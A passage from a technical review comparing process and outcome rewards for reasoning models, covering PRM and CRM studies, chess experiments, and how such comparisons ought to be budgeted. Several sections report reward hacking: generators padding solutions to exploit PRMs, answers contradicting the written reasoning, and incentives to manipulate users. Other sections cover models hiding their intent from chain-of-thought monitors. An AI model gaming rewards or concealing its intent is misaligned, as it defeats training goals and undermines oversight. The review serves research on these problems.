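Jia and colleagues' theorem covers data collected in advance. They leave to future work the online case, in which the generator produces new data as it changes, as it did in the training of R1-Zero. The theorem is also stated in terms of the number of labelled sequences and omits the compute needed to sample them, score them and tune the training run, so it can't be used to tell which method would do better with 1,000 GPU-hours. Its guarantee concerns total reward, so if only the final answer earns a reward, it does not rule out false steps that lead to right answers.

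### Rewarding progress instead of position

The same authors prove a result that bears more directly on Monte Carlo step labels. A soft label estimates the chance of success after a step if a fixed completer finishes the solution. Reinforcement-learning theory calls this a Q-value. Jia and colleagues show that using Q-values as step rewards can lead to the wrong policy, while the *change* in the chance of success, called the advantage, is safe. (This advantage compares a step with the position before it, whereas GRPO's compares a solution with its group.)

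In an invented example, a solution needs two more steps. After step X, the completer succeeds half the time, although the best next step makes success certain. After step Y, every next step gives an 80% chance of success. The best plan is X followed by the best next step.

| | Chance of success after each step | Sum of Q-values | Change at each step | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then the best step | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.15, +0.50 | 0.35 |
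| Y, then any step | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.15, 0 | 0.15 |

Training on the sum of Q-values favours Y and solves 80% of problems instead of all of them. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which training on Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum reward. The step-by-step changes in the chance of success add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, so maximising their sum also maximises success. The starting chance here is 0.65, assuming the completer chooses X and Y equally often.

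Another weakness of Q-values as rewards is that they are never negative, so each additional step can raise the sum. Implicit PRMs avoid this by rewarding each step with the difference between successive partial scores.

### A small controlled test

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares the reward formulas while holding most other things equal. A New York University team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. Each run used a single GPU and made 580 updates, each on 64 problems with five samples per problem, for a total of about 186,000 solutions. Scoring used almost no compute because there was no reward model.

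The next table gives accuracy on all 1,319 test problems. The last three columns come from 45 test questions, split equally among easy, medium and hard. Trace validity is the share of solutions whose reasoning is logically well formed. The length column gives the average deviation from the number of steps in the written solution.

| Reward | Test accuracy | Trace validity | Length deviation | Steps matching the reference |
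|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| λ = 0.1 | 49.30% | not given | not given | not given |
| λ = 0.5 | 57.40% | not given | not given | not given |
| λ = 0.9 | 61.10% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |

Accuracy rises with the weight on process rewards, apart from the dip at λ = 0.1. But the study's own table contradicts the abstract's claim that process-only training gives more valid steps and solution lengths closer to those of the written solutions. Process-only training gave the lowest trace validity, the longest solutions, and the lowest share of steps matching the reference, which is what its reward measured. The trace-validity gap between process-only and outcome-only training is eight questions out of 45, or about 1.9 standard errors, so its direction is likely but not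 certain. The gap between process-only training and the λ = 0.9 mixture is about four standard errors.

The accuracy of 63.73% is doubtful. The team took its accuracies from the training software's average reward on the test problems. For outcome-only training, that average is the accuracy, and 53.75% corresponds to 709 right answers. But no whole number of right answers gives 63.73%, since 840 would be 63.68% and 841 would be 63.76%. The evaluation may have used the process reward as well, which would make the figure an average share of correct steps. A smoothed curve or a misprint could also explain it. The earlier calculation that process rewards lead by about five standard errors assumed that both figures count right answers.

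Each figure also comes from a single training run, and the authors call the ten-point gap indicative. The score at λ = 0.1 was lower than with outcome rewards alone, which could be due to conflicting signals, as they suggest, or to variation between runs.

Supervision and compute were also unequal. The process reward needs a written solution to every problem, whereas the outcome reward needs only an answer. The process-only run also used more compute for the same number of samples, because its solutions were longer and took more tokens to generate and train on. The test can't show whether step feedback helps assign credit within a solution, because the process reward combines the step results into one number, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token.

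### How a generator learns to exploit a PRM

Exploitation takes a different form when a learned PRM provides the reward. The PRM is trained on solutions from an earlier generator, but reinforcement learning moves the new generator towards text unlike those solutions. Any text that the PRM wrongly scores highly then becomes more common.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) report in *Linking Process to Outcome* that when a seven-billion-parameter generator was trained only on step scores from a PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the solutions became long and extremely repetitive. A likely reason is that restating something true is never a wrong step. If the reward adds up step scores, each harmless step scored 0.95 adds almost a full point. If it multiplies them, each one lowers the reward only slightly.

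Agrawal and colleagues saw a similar split when they used the product of a PRM's step scores as the whole reward. The PRM score rose during training while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. In one of their examples, a circle is inscribed in a square, a smaller square in that circle, and a smaller circle in that square, and the task is to find the ratio of the smallest circle's area to the largest square's, which is π/8. The trained model wrote orderly, numbered steps, starting with a restatement of the problem, and earned a high PRM score for a wrong answer.

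The scores were also less reliable on harder problems. On MATH-500 they agreed reasonably well with correctness, but on OlympiadBench and DAPO-MATH many correct solutions got low scores. This weakens the case for PRMs in reinforcement learning, because step rewards could add most on hard problems, where outcome rewards are usually zero.

### Conditional reward models and PRIME

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the conditional reward model (CRM), estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the whole solution succeeds is then the product of the terms 1 − h(t), and the reward for each step is

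r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

If h is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.70 at three steps, the rewards are −0.05, −0.05 and −1.20. They add up to −1.31, which is the logarithm of the estimated success probability, 0.27. No step's reward can exceed 0, so adding unnecessary steps to a solution can't raise the total.

This design borrows from potential-based reward shaping, a method that adds the change in some measure of progress to the true reward and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the true reward. When a CRM supplies the only reward, training maximises the CRM's estimate of success, and the generator could still learn to exploit a systematic error in that estimate.

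PRIME (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model during training, so the reward model keeps learning from the generator's new solutions. It uses implicit rewards and needs answer checks throughout training. Zhang and colleagues included PRIME as a baseline. All their generators started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on the same set of maths problems. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, with the average over all six test sets they used.

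| Reward during training | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM only | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| CRM only | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 48.5 |
| CRM and answer check | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 49.7 |
| PRIME (with answer check) | 81.2 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 44.5 |

Ordinary PRM rewards did clearly worse than the answer check alone. CRM rewards did better than the answer check, but the averages exaggerate the lead because each AIME set has only 30 problems and counts as much as MATH-500. On AIME 2024, the generator trained with CRM alone solved 13 problems, compared with 9 for the answer check and 10 for the two together. On MATH-500, CRM alone solved eight more problems than the answer check, and the two together solved 21 more, a lead of about 1.6 standard errors.

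In a rival team's re-run, PRIME scored five points higher on MATH-500 and nine points lower on Minerva Math than with the answer check alone. These results don't establish how well PRIME works when its own developers tune it.

The CRM also used more compute than the answer check because it learned from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the first-error labels, best-of-128 accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 49.2% of an outcome reward model. With a tenth of the labels, it was 47.6%. The comparison lacks an outcome-only run with the extra sampling compute.

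### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

When a group contains both right and wrong solutions, VeriGate relies on the answer check. It uses the PRM only when every solution in the group is wrong, a case in which the answer check alone gives GRPO no training signal. Each step's value is then the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give values of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. VeriGate subtracts the average value over all steps in the group, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the step.

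Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if the values of all steps for a problem shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor, so a phrase that raises every value equally doesn't change them. The proof doesn't cover changes that affect only some solutions. With positive step scores, a longer solution has larger sums at its early steps, so padding one solution could still raise its advantages.

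The abstract gives average relative gains over outcome-only GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Because the gains are relative, the larger model's rise from two to three of the 30 AIME problems counts as 50%. In percentage points, the average gains on the six test sets are 3.0 for the smaller generator and 1.6 for the larger. The next table gives the averages for the smaller generator.

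| Reward | Average accuracy on six sets |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Outcome only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step values, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the difference comes from restricting when the PRM is used. With that restriction, the crude product of step scores comes within 1.1 points of VeriGate. Without the restriction, both ways of using the PRM do worse than outcome rewards alone. Correcting a bias in GRPO, without step rewards, gives 1.8 points of VeriGate's 3.0-point gain.

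VeriGate scores only some of the groups, which also saves compute. If 40% of groups need the seven-billion-parameter PRM, training the small generator takes about 47% more arithmetic than outcome-only training. Agrawal and colleagues did not test an outcome-only run with 47% more samples per problem, which might also have produced fewer all-wrong groups.

They argue that VeriGate improves the reasoning as well as the answers, and they tested this with a second PRM that was not used in training. On the hard problems, this second PRM, from Math-Shepherd, gave VeriGate's solutions an average score of 0.142, compared with 0.033 for solutions from a generator trained on the product of PRM scores. The PRM used in training gave the opposite ranking, with 0.201 for VeriGate and 0.508 for the product-trained generator. This is good evidence that the product-trained generator had learned the quirks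 of one PRM, but weaker evidence that VeriGate reasons better, because the two generators solved almost the same share of these problems (1.6% and 1.7%) and no one had read the solutions to check which PRM's scores were more accurate.

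## Right answers from wrong reasoning, and why it matters for safety

Two training methods can reach the same accuracy but differ in how often their correct answers come from faulty reasoning. Suppose two generators each solve 80 of 100 problems, but 4 of one generator's correct solutions contain a false step, compared with 24 of the other's. They would tie if only final answers were scored. DeepMind's two main generators in 2022 also tied on final answers, with a smaller difference in reasoning than in this example.

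The pencil problem shows how such a difference arises. Take a GRPO group with the sound solution A, the false positive C, and three copies of the wrong-answer solution B. Final-answer rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so A and C both get an advantage of about 1.2. Training then reinforces the false claim that each class gets 9 pencils as strongly as the correct division. If the reward is instead the share of steps before the first error, A gets 1 and the others get 0.4, which gives A an advantage of 2 and C an advantage of −0.5. C's reasoning also gives the right answer only to the original question, and anyone using it to find how many pencils each class gets would read 9 instead of 30.

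### The safety case for judging steps

In their post for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that nobody can fully specify a goal such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Developers therefore train on measurable proxies, which can't completely separate what is good from what seems good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect more capable systems to score well on these proxies in ways people would not want, such as by interfering with sensors or corrupting institutions. They would rather build systems from parts whose roles people understand. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to rely on when they built the James Webb Space Telescope, but they expected it to work because they understood the plan and the modules.

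They also argue that outcome training speeds up the development of the wrong abilities. Feedback comes quickly on whether a video keeps people watching or a short conversation persuades them, but it may take decades to learn whether a policy worked. Process supervision could help with questions like the last one because it doesn't require waiting for the result.

Uesato and colleagues explain how process feedback removes an incentive to tamper. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant learns from users' total satisfaction. Honest advice gets a rating of 0.8 today and 0.6 on each of the next ten days, for a total of 6.8. Nudging the user towards simpler tastes gets 0.3 today and 0.9 on each of those days, for a total of 9.3, so training favours the nudge. If a reviewer instead rates each action when the assistant takes it, and later events don't change that rating, training favours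 honest advice, by 0.8 to 0.3. As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, the assistant can still influence the user's preferences, but it no longer gets any reward for the later effects.

Developers could instead keep outcome training and penalise tampering whenever they find it. The DeepMind team objects that this covers only the tampering people can detect, and it is hard to tell whether a system has changed someone's preferences.

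The protection also depends on how the step labels are made. A person rating a step may judge the step itself or the result it led to. Monte Carlo step labels depend entirely on results, because they measure how often rollouts from a step succeed. An agent trained on such labels would again be rewarded for the later effects of its actions. Making step labels from rollouts instead of human judgment may preserve some of their accuracy benefit, but it gives up this protection.

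Judging steps directly also requires people who understand the task. Uesato and colleagues think process supervision will need help from experts, training or AI tools to compete in general. A system made of understandable parts also may not be easy to understand as a whole. A program with thousands of readable lines can still fail in ways nobody expected, while a system trained for one known outcome may be fairly predictable. If so, it might be better to use scarce human attention to improve the outcome measure.

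### The "negative alignment tax" once costs count

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues worried that this tax discourages adoption, because developers face pressure to release the most capable model. They hoped that a negative tax, where the safer method performs better, would lead more developers to use process supervision. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected competitive pressure to favor end-to-end training instead, since it can almost always improve a single metric, even though the system's parts then lose their separate meaning.

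In 2023, the OpenAI team measured a gain in accuracy from process supervision. They also argued that it is safer, but didn't test this. They scored only final answers, so the results can't show that any model's reasoning became sounder.

The measured part depends on the budget. For a total budget B covering labels, compute and tuning, the tax is

tax(B) = accuracy of the best outcome-supervised method at B − accuracy of the process-supervised method at B

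In the 2023 study, process supervision beat outcome supervision by 5.8 points, but only the process side had about 800,000 human step labels. Later results are less favourable to process supervision when the step labels are generated with compute. The implicit PRM described earlier learned from outcome labels and matched a PRM trained on rollout labels, using about 1/39 of the compute. If this holds more widely, PRMs trained on rollout labels have no advantage over outcome supervision at equal compute, and may do worse. Well-chosen human labels like those in PRM800K could still give process supervision an advantage, since that comparison did not match them on cost.

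If the tax is zero, the argument about adoption is much weaker, because developers would gain no accuracy by switching. The safety arguments would be unaffected, since none of them relies on higher accuracy. A positive tax might also be affordable. The earlier rough estimate of 5,800 hours to label PRM800K is about three person-years, which is little for a large laboratory. The cost would matter more if every new subject needed its own expert labellers.

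### Outcome and process rewards in chess

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of reward in chess, where a strong chess program can check the analysis as well as the chosen move. They call their method verifiable process supervision (VPS). The model reads a position (27 legal moves on average), writes an analysis of several candidate moves, and names the best one.

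The team first trained each model to imitate 10,000 synthetic analyses built from the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Each analysis covers three moves. It gives each move's likely continuation, advantage in pawns and chance of winning, and notes any capture, check or forced mate. The wording is fixed, so a simple program can find and check each claim without a reward model.

The models then trained with GRPO on chess puzzles for 300 updates, each with 128 positions and eight samples per position, or about 307,000 solutions in total. The reward was

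reward = format score + score for the chosen move + λ × weighted average of the claim scores

Outcome-only training leaves out the last term, and VPS sets λ to 1. A small separate network scores the chosen move by estimating the chance of winning after it, so the outcome reward is graded, unlike the right-or-wrong rewards in maths.

The claim scores come from seven checks. A stated chance of winning earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and none if it is 10 or more points away, with credit falling linearly in between. A claim of 80% when Stockfish gives 75% earns about half. Another check tests consistency: whether the model chose the move to which it gave the highest chance of winning. During training, the checks on which the model does worst get more weight.

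The next table shows results for two eight-billion-parameter models. Win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated chance of winning and Stockfish's, and continuation match is the share of predicted follow-up moves that agree with Stockfish's.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Continuation match | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 32.3% | 96.1% |
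| Qwen3, then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3, then VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 37.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 34.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, then VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 36.2% | 98.5% |

The two rewards tie on accuracy, since gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 points are far too small to detect with 1,000 test puzzles, but they differ widely on the reasoning measures. The accuracy comparison is closer to a matched budget than most. Both sides used the same starting models and number of samples, and an update took about 3% longer with VPS (about 630 seconds versus 610). That figure leaves out the Stockfish analysis of the training positions, which the team ran in advance, and the work of designing seven checks.

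Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. After imitation training, outcome-only GRPO reached 76.0% accuracy and VPS reached 76.3%. But the final answer matched the conclusion of the written reasoning in only 62.1% of GRPO solutions, compared with 88.9% for VPS. If both GRPO figures cover the whole test set, the model's right answer contradicted its written reasoning on at least 13.9% of problems (76.0 + 37.9 − 100), or about 18% of the problems it got right.

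### How much the reasoning measures prove

VPS was trained on the same kinds of checks that the table reports, so some improvement on them was expected. The GSM8K experiments give some evidence of a wider effect. When training used only the answer-consistency check, which doesn't test arithmetic directly, the share of correct arithmetic claims rose to 86.3%, from 63.8% after imitation training. But correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Solution C correctly calculates that 90 ÷ 10 is 9, but wrongly treats 9 as the number of pencils per class.

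The win-rate error also mixes false claims with missing ones, because the scoring rule counts an omitted win rate as an error of 100 points, the maximum. After outcome-only training, a four-billion-parameter model had an error of 100 and a consistency of zero, probably because it had mostly stopped writing win rates. Kim and colleagues report that outcome-trained models often omitted the figures or gave nearly the same one for every move. Leaving out win rates makes an analysis less useful to a reader, but it is not the same as reasoning falsely.

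In a separate test, three language models rated the analyses from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. At matched accuracy, the Qwen3 model trained with VPS averaged 3.42, and the one trained only on outcomes averaged 2.58. However, the outcome-only model in this test had skipped the imitation stage and wrote freely. The clarity instructions favour specific moves and win rates, which the imitation stage teaches, and the judges were instructed to ignore numerical accuracy when rating relevance and completeness. The ratings therefore partly reward the taught format. One human reader rated 50 analyses, and the rankings agreed well with one judge's (correlations of 0.69 to 0.89).

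Another experiment used a language model's ratings as the process reward. GPT-4o-mini scored each analysis on the same four qualities during training, which took about 25% more time. Two other models then rated the resulting analyses at 2.25 and 2.65, below the 2.71 that both gave the Qwen3 model trained only on outcomes. They rated VPS at 3.42 and 3.50. Kim and colleagues noticed that the trained model had started to "think out loud", and they suspect that GPT-4o-mini mistook this style for careful reasoning.

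### The case against rewarding written reasoning

People can learn from a model's written reasoning only if it reflects what the model is doing. Rewarding particular kinds of reasoning encourages the model to write whatever scores well, as earlier experiments with PRM scores showed. This wastes training in maths, and in an agent it could also make possible misbehaviour harder to detect.

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's reasoning models exploited loopholes when they could, and that another language model could detect this by reading their reasoning. Penalising the "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. A drop in objectionable reasoning after such training is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour has improved.

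OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, but that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in training, data or scale could weaken this advantage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes that intention down.

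OpenAI's policy of avoiding "direct optimization pressure" on the reasoning during reinforcement learning predates the 2025 findings. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical forum post, quotes the company's December 2024 statement of this policy. OpenAI later disclosed that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning of several released models, in a post that *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* dates to 7 May 2026. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

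The 2025 experiments penalised unwanted reasoning on purpose, while the accidental grading in 2026 had no clear effect. A small process reward might therefore do little harm, but no one has established a safe amount.

In September 2026, OpenAI published reinforcement learning guidelines recommending that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The recommendation doesn't show that every OpenAI grader already works this way. Two months later, OpenAI proposed using monitorability as a criterion for letting models pass a first capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the proposal to the company's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

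### Reward models, generators and actions

This objection applies more to some uses of step judgements than to others. OpenAI's advice about graders is compatible with its 2023 method, because that method didn't train the generator on the PRM's scores. For the same reason, the method can't make the generator's reasoning easier to follow.

The objection does apply when step judgements train the generator, as in PRM-based reinforcement learning and VPS. Kim and colleagues reward claims in the model's thinking section, which OpenAI advises keeping away from graders. They check the claims against Stockfish's analysis, so a claim can't earn credit just by sounding careful. But while Stockfish provides a reference for the chance of winning, a program has no reference for a motive that the model leaves out.

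Kim and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis affects the answer. When they altered the order of the win rates in the text, the VPS model changed its final move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the outcome-trained model. This is good evidence that the VPS model uses what it has written, though its consistency reward trains it to do so. The test also can't show how the model produced the win rates, since the model could choose a move early and then write figures to fit.

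One possible compromise is to grade only the solution a model shows the user, not its private reasoning. The 2022 and 2023 studies can't test this, because their models wrote a single reasoning trace that served as both.

The tampering argument is mainly about actions. Uesato and colleagues note that the distinction between outcome and process feedback applies to any sequence of actions, not only reasoning steps. For an AI business adviser, Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest training it to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who is helped by AI tools, instead of training it on eventual profits. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a forum post, describes a similar arrangement for a project to design cheaper lidar sensors for cars. People periodically pick a printout of the AI's work at random, judge how much they like it compared with the alternatives, and train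 the AI on that judgment.

A reviewer can judge a proposed action without rewarding the private reasoning behind it. The agent would still not be rewarded for the action's later effects, and training would put no direct pressure on the reasoning that monitors read. Some indirect pressure would remain, because training on actions also changes the reasoning that leads to them. The maths studies give little guidance on how much accuracy such a method would lose, because a harmful action, unlike most wrong steps in maths, can help an agent reach its goal.

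## What a matched-budget comparison would need to show

A fair comparison would give every method the same total budget for labels, compute and tuning, divided in whatever way works best for that method. None of the studies described so far does this, although a team could do it with open models and existing maths datasets.

### One budget in one unit

GPU-hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time) are a practical unit of compute because they reflect the difference in speed between reading and writing text, but they are comparable only on the same hardware. *CompassPlay* (2026), which rewards one model for its effect on the training of another, used different GPUs for programming and for formal proofs, so it compares GPU-hours only within each subject. If a team also publishes its token counts, others can recalculate the GPU-hours for their own hardware.

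To include human labelling in a compute budget, a comparison needs an exchange rate, the number of GPU-hours that cost as much as one hour of labelling. The rate depends on wages, the skill the labels require and hardware prices, so the comparison should report results under several rates. The rough estimate of 5,800 hours for labelling PRM800K converts to 11,600 GPU-hours at a rate of 2, 58,000 at a rate of 10, and 290,000 at a rate of 50.

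It also helps to report the break-even rate, the price of an hour of labelling at which the two methods cost the same. Suppose process supervision reaches 70% accuracy with 1,000 hours of labelling and 2,000 GPU-hours, and outcome supervision needs 12,000 GPU-hours to reach the same accuracy. The break-even rate is (12,000 − 2,000)/1,000, or 10 GPU-hours per hour of labelling. Process supervision is cheaper for a developer who pays labellers less than that.

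The team must also state how many problems the finished system will solve, because training happens once and sampling happens for every problem. If training a reward model takes as much compute as generating a million solutions, it adds the equivalent of 2,000 solutions per problem for a system that solves 500 problems, but only one per problem for a system that solves a million.

### The arms

| Arm | Source of the labels | Ways to spend a larger budget |
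|---|---|---|
| Final-answer labels | Answer key | More solutions, a larger ORM, a judge that writes out its assessment |
| Human step labels | Readers who mark the first error | More solutions, more readers per solution, better selection |
| Monte Carlo step labels | Answer key, through rollouts | More solutions, more rollouts per step, a stronger completer |
| Implicit step rewards | Answer key | More solutions, a larger model |
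| Majority voting | None | More samples per test problem |

Part of the budget for the trained arms can also be moved from training to test-time samples. The comparison needs two versions, one in which reward models choose among solutions from a fixed generator and one in which the rewards train the generator. The 2022 tie was mainly between generators and the 2023 gap was between reward models, so a single combined result would mix the two again. In the reinforcement-learning version, the outcome-only arm should be allowed to use larger groups of samples.

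A matched-budget comparison would also benefit from an arm trained on both step and outcome labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps the step-labelled data fixed and adds between one and nine times as much outcome-labelled data to each training batch. More outcome data substantially improved both beam search and reinforcement learning, and the mixture beat step labels alone at every model size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The extra data required more compute, so a matched test would let the process-only arm use the same amount of compute on more step labels.

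*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines another intermediate arm, with labels only every k steps. This might save less human effort than it seems to, because a reader judging step 8 probably has to follow steps 5 to 7 anyway.

### Tuning runs and whole curves

Each arm should get the same number of tuning runs, and the compute for those runs should come out of its budget. Choosing the rule for combining step scores counts as tuning, since *SPARE* found that this choice can decide whether a PRM beats an ORM. The team should choose settings on validation problems and keep the test problems for the end. Otherwise the method with more tries gains an advantage from luck, as with DeepMind's five rounds. The best of 12 equally good settings with independent errors would look about 1.6 standard errors better than it is, and the best of four about 1.0.

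Giving both methods the same number of tuning runs may still put process supervision at a slight disadvantage, because it has more settings to choose. In *ToolComp*, for example, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) had to decide whether a "step" for a tool-using model was a whole cycle of thought, tool call and result, or each part separately. Plotting the best validation score against the number of tuning runs would show whether either method was still improving when its runs ran out.

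Training runs with the same number of epochs do not use equal compute either. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) reports that an epoch of training agents to operate a graphical interface took an average of 167 seconds with an outcome reward, 388 seconds with a standard process reward, and 188 seconds with a cheaper reward for reaching milestones. In the seven hours that 150 epochs of outcome training took, training with the standard process reward would have completed about 64 epochs. Comparing the two after 150 epochs each therefore gives standard process training 2.3 times as much machine time.

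Counting samples can mislead in the same way. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method with PRM scores and eight samples per problem generally matched or beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16. According to the paper, its budgets do not fully count the PRM's scoring. By the earlier formula of 4G + V operations per sample, halving the samples saves arithmetic only if V is less than 4G. If the PRM reads each solution once, this means it must be less than four times the size of the generator.

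The team should run every arm at five or six budgets, each twice the last, and compare the curves. Singhi and colleagues did this for test-time compute, and it reversed a conclusion drawn from comparing methods at equal numbers of solutions. At each budget, each arm should divide its budget in the way that did best on the validation problems. When methods run at different speeds, *CompassPlay* takes each method's result from the last evaluation completed within the budget.

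Step rewards can do well in a matched-budget comparison. *Back on Track* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of adding one token at a time. On programming tasks with equal GPU budgets, training with step-aware rewards reached a higher reward in less time than the baseline, even though each update took longer. The comparison measured reward during training, which is weaker evidence than accuracy on new problems.

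### What to measure

A matched-budget comparison would mainly need to measure final-answer error, trace error, performance in new domains, and cost. Graders who don't know which method produced a solution should judge its trace. The comparison should also report trace error on the problems that both methods solved, so that it covers the same set for each.

A combined measure is the share of all problems that a model answers correctly with sound reasoning. It is 76% for a model with 80% accuracy and 5% trace error, and about 65% for one with 81% accuracy and 20% trace error. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) uses a strict accuracy of this kind, counting an answer as correct only if the reasoning also passes a check.

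A comparison would need to report results for each new domain separately, because an average can hide opposite effects. In that study, one mix of training problems beat another by 5.5 points overall, but it led by 9.2 points on deductive problems and trailed by 2.5 on inductive ones. When Fan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter judge only on outcomes, its accuracy at finding the first error rose by 17.2 points on one set of agent tasks and fell by 3.2 on another.

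Tool use is a natural test outside maths. Nath and colleagues wrote 485 problems that require a chain of tool calls, with answers checked by people. They trained reward models on synthetic data and used them to rank solutions. The PRM picked a correct solution more often than the ORM, by 19% for a base model's solutions and by 11% for a fine-tuned model's.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* recommends reporting total compute along with the compute used to generate solutions, update the generator and run the reward model. A matched-budget study would also report labelling hours and tuning runs.

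### How many test problems

For a paired test, let D now be the share of problems that one method solves and the other fails. If the true gap in accuracy is δ, the number of problems needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / δ² = 7.84 × D / δ²

For D = 10% and a gap of two points, this is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02², or 1,960 problems.

| Problems on which the methods disagree | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 4-point gap |
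|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 245 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,960 | 490 |
| 20% | 15,680 | 3,920 | 980 |
| 30% | 23,520 | 5,880 | 1,470 |

The 500 test problems used in 2023 were enough to detect a gap of about four points if exactly one of the two systems being compared was right on 10% of the problems. They were enough to detect the 5.8-point gap that Lightman and colleagues found as long as that share was below about 21%. Detecting the 0.7-point gap between DeepMind's reward models would have required about 16,000 problems at a 10% share.

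A pilot run should estimate D, the share of problems on which the two models disagree, which may well be higher than 10%. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* reports a 5.5-point gap on 11,700 problems, with a paired 95% interval of 4.5 to 6.4 points. If the paper scores each problem as right or wrong, an interval of that width means the two models disagreed on about 27% of them.

Failing to find a gap between two methods does not show that they are equal. If the true gap is zero and D is 10%, a comparison needs about 2,140 problems to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than two points in either direction.

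Adding test problems doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and a team trains each method three times. With 1,960 test problems, this variation lowers the chance of detecting a two-point gap from 80% to about 45%. Getting back to 80% would take ten runs per method and about 3,200 test problems. MATH has 12,500 problems, so this would leave about 9,300 for training and validation.

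Comparing five arms in pairs at six budgets gives 60 comparisons, of which about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The team should name its main comparison in advance, such as final-answer labels against human step labels at a middle budget.

Trace error needs its own sample-size calculation. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 correct solutions per method. With five methods and two readers per solution, that is about 4,300 readings, close to the 4,000 that DeepMind collected.

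### How existing studies compare

| Study | What it held equal | Several total budgets? | Did people read the reasoning? | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Test-time samples | No | Yes, 200 solutions per model | 1,319 |
| Lightman and colleagues | Test-time samples; training solutions at small scale | No | No | 500 |
| Wang and colleagues | Training solutions | No | No | 1,319 and 500 |
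| Yuan and colleagues | Training solutions | No | No | 500 |
| Singhi and colleagues | Test-time compute | Yes | No | 128 on MATH |
| *Reward Granularity in RLVR* | Samples and updates | No | No | 1,319 |
| Kim and colleagues | Samples; training time within 3% | No | One reader, 50 analyses | 1,000 |
| *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* | Training compute, without the PRM's own training | Three levels | No | 500 |

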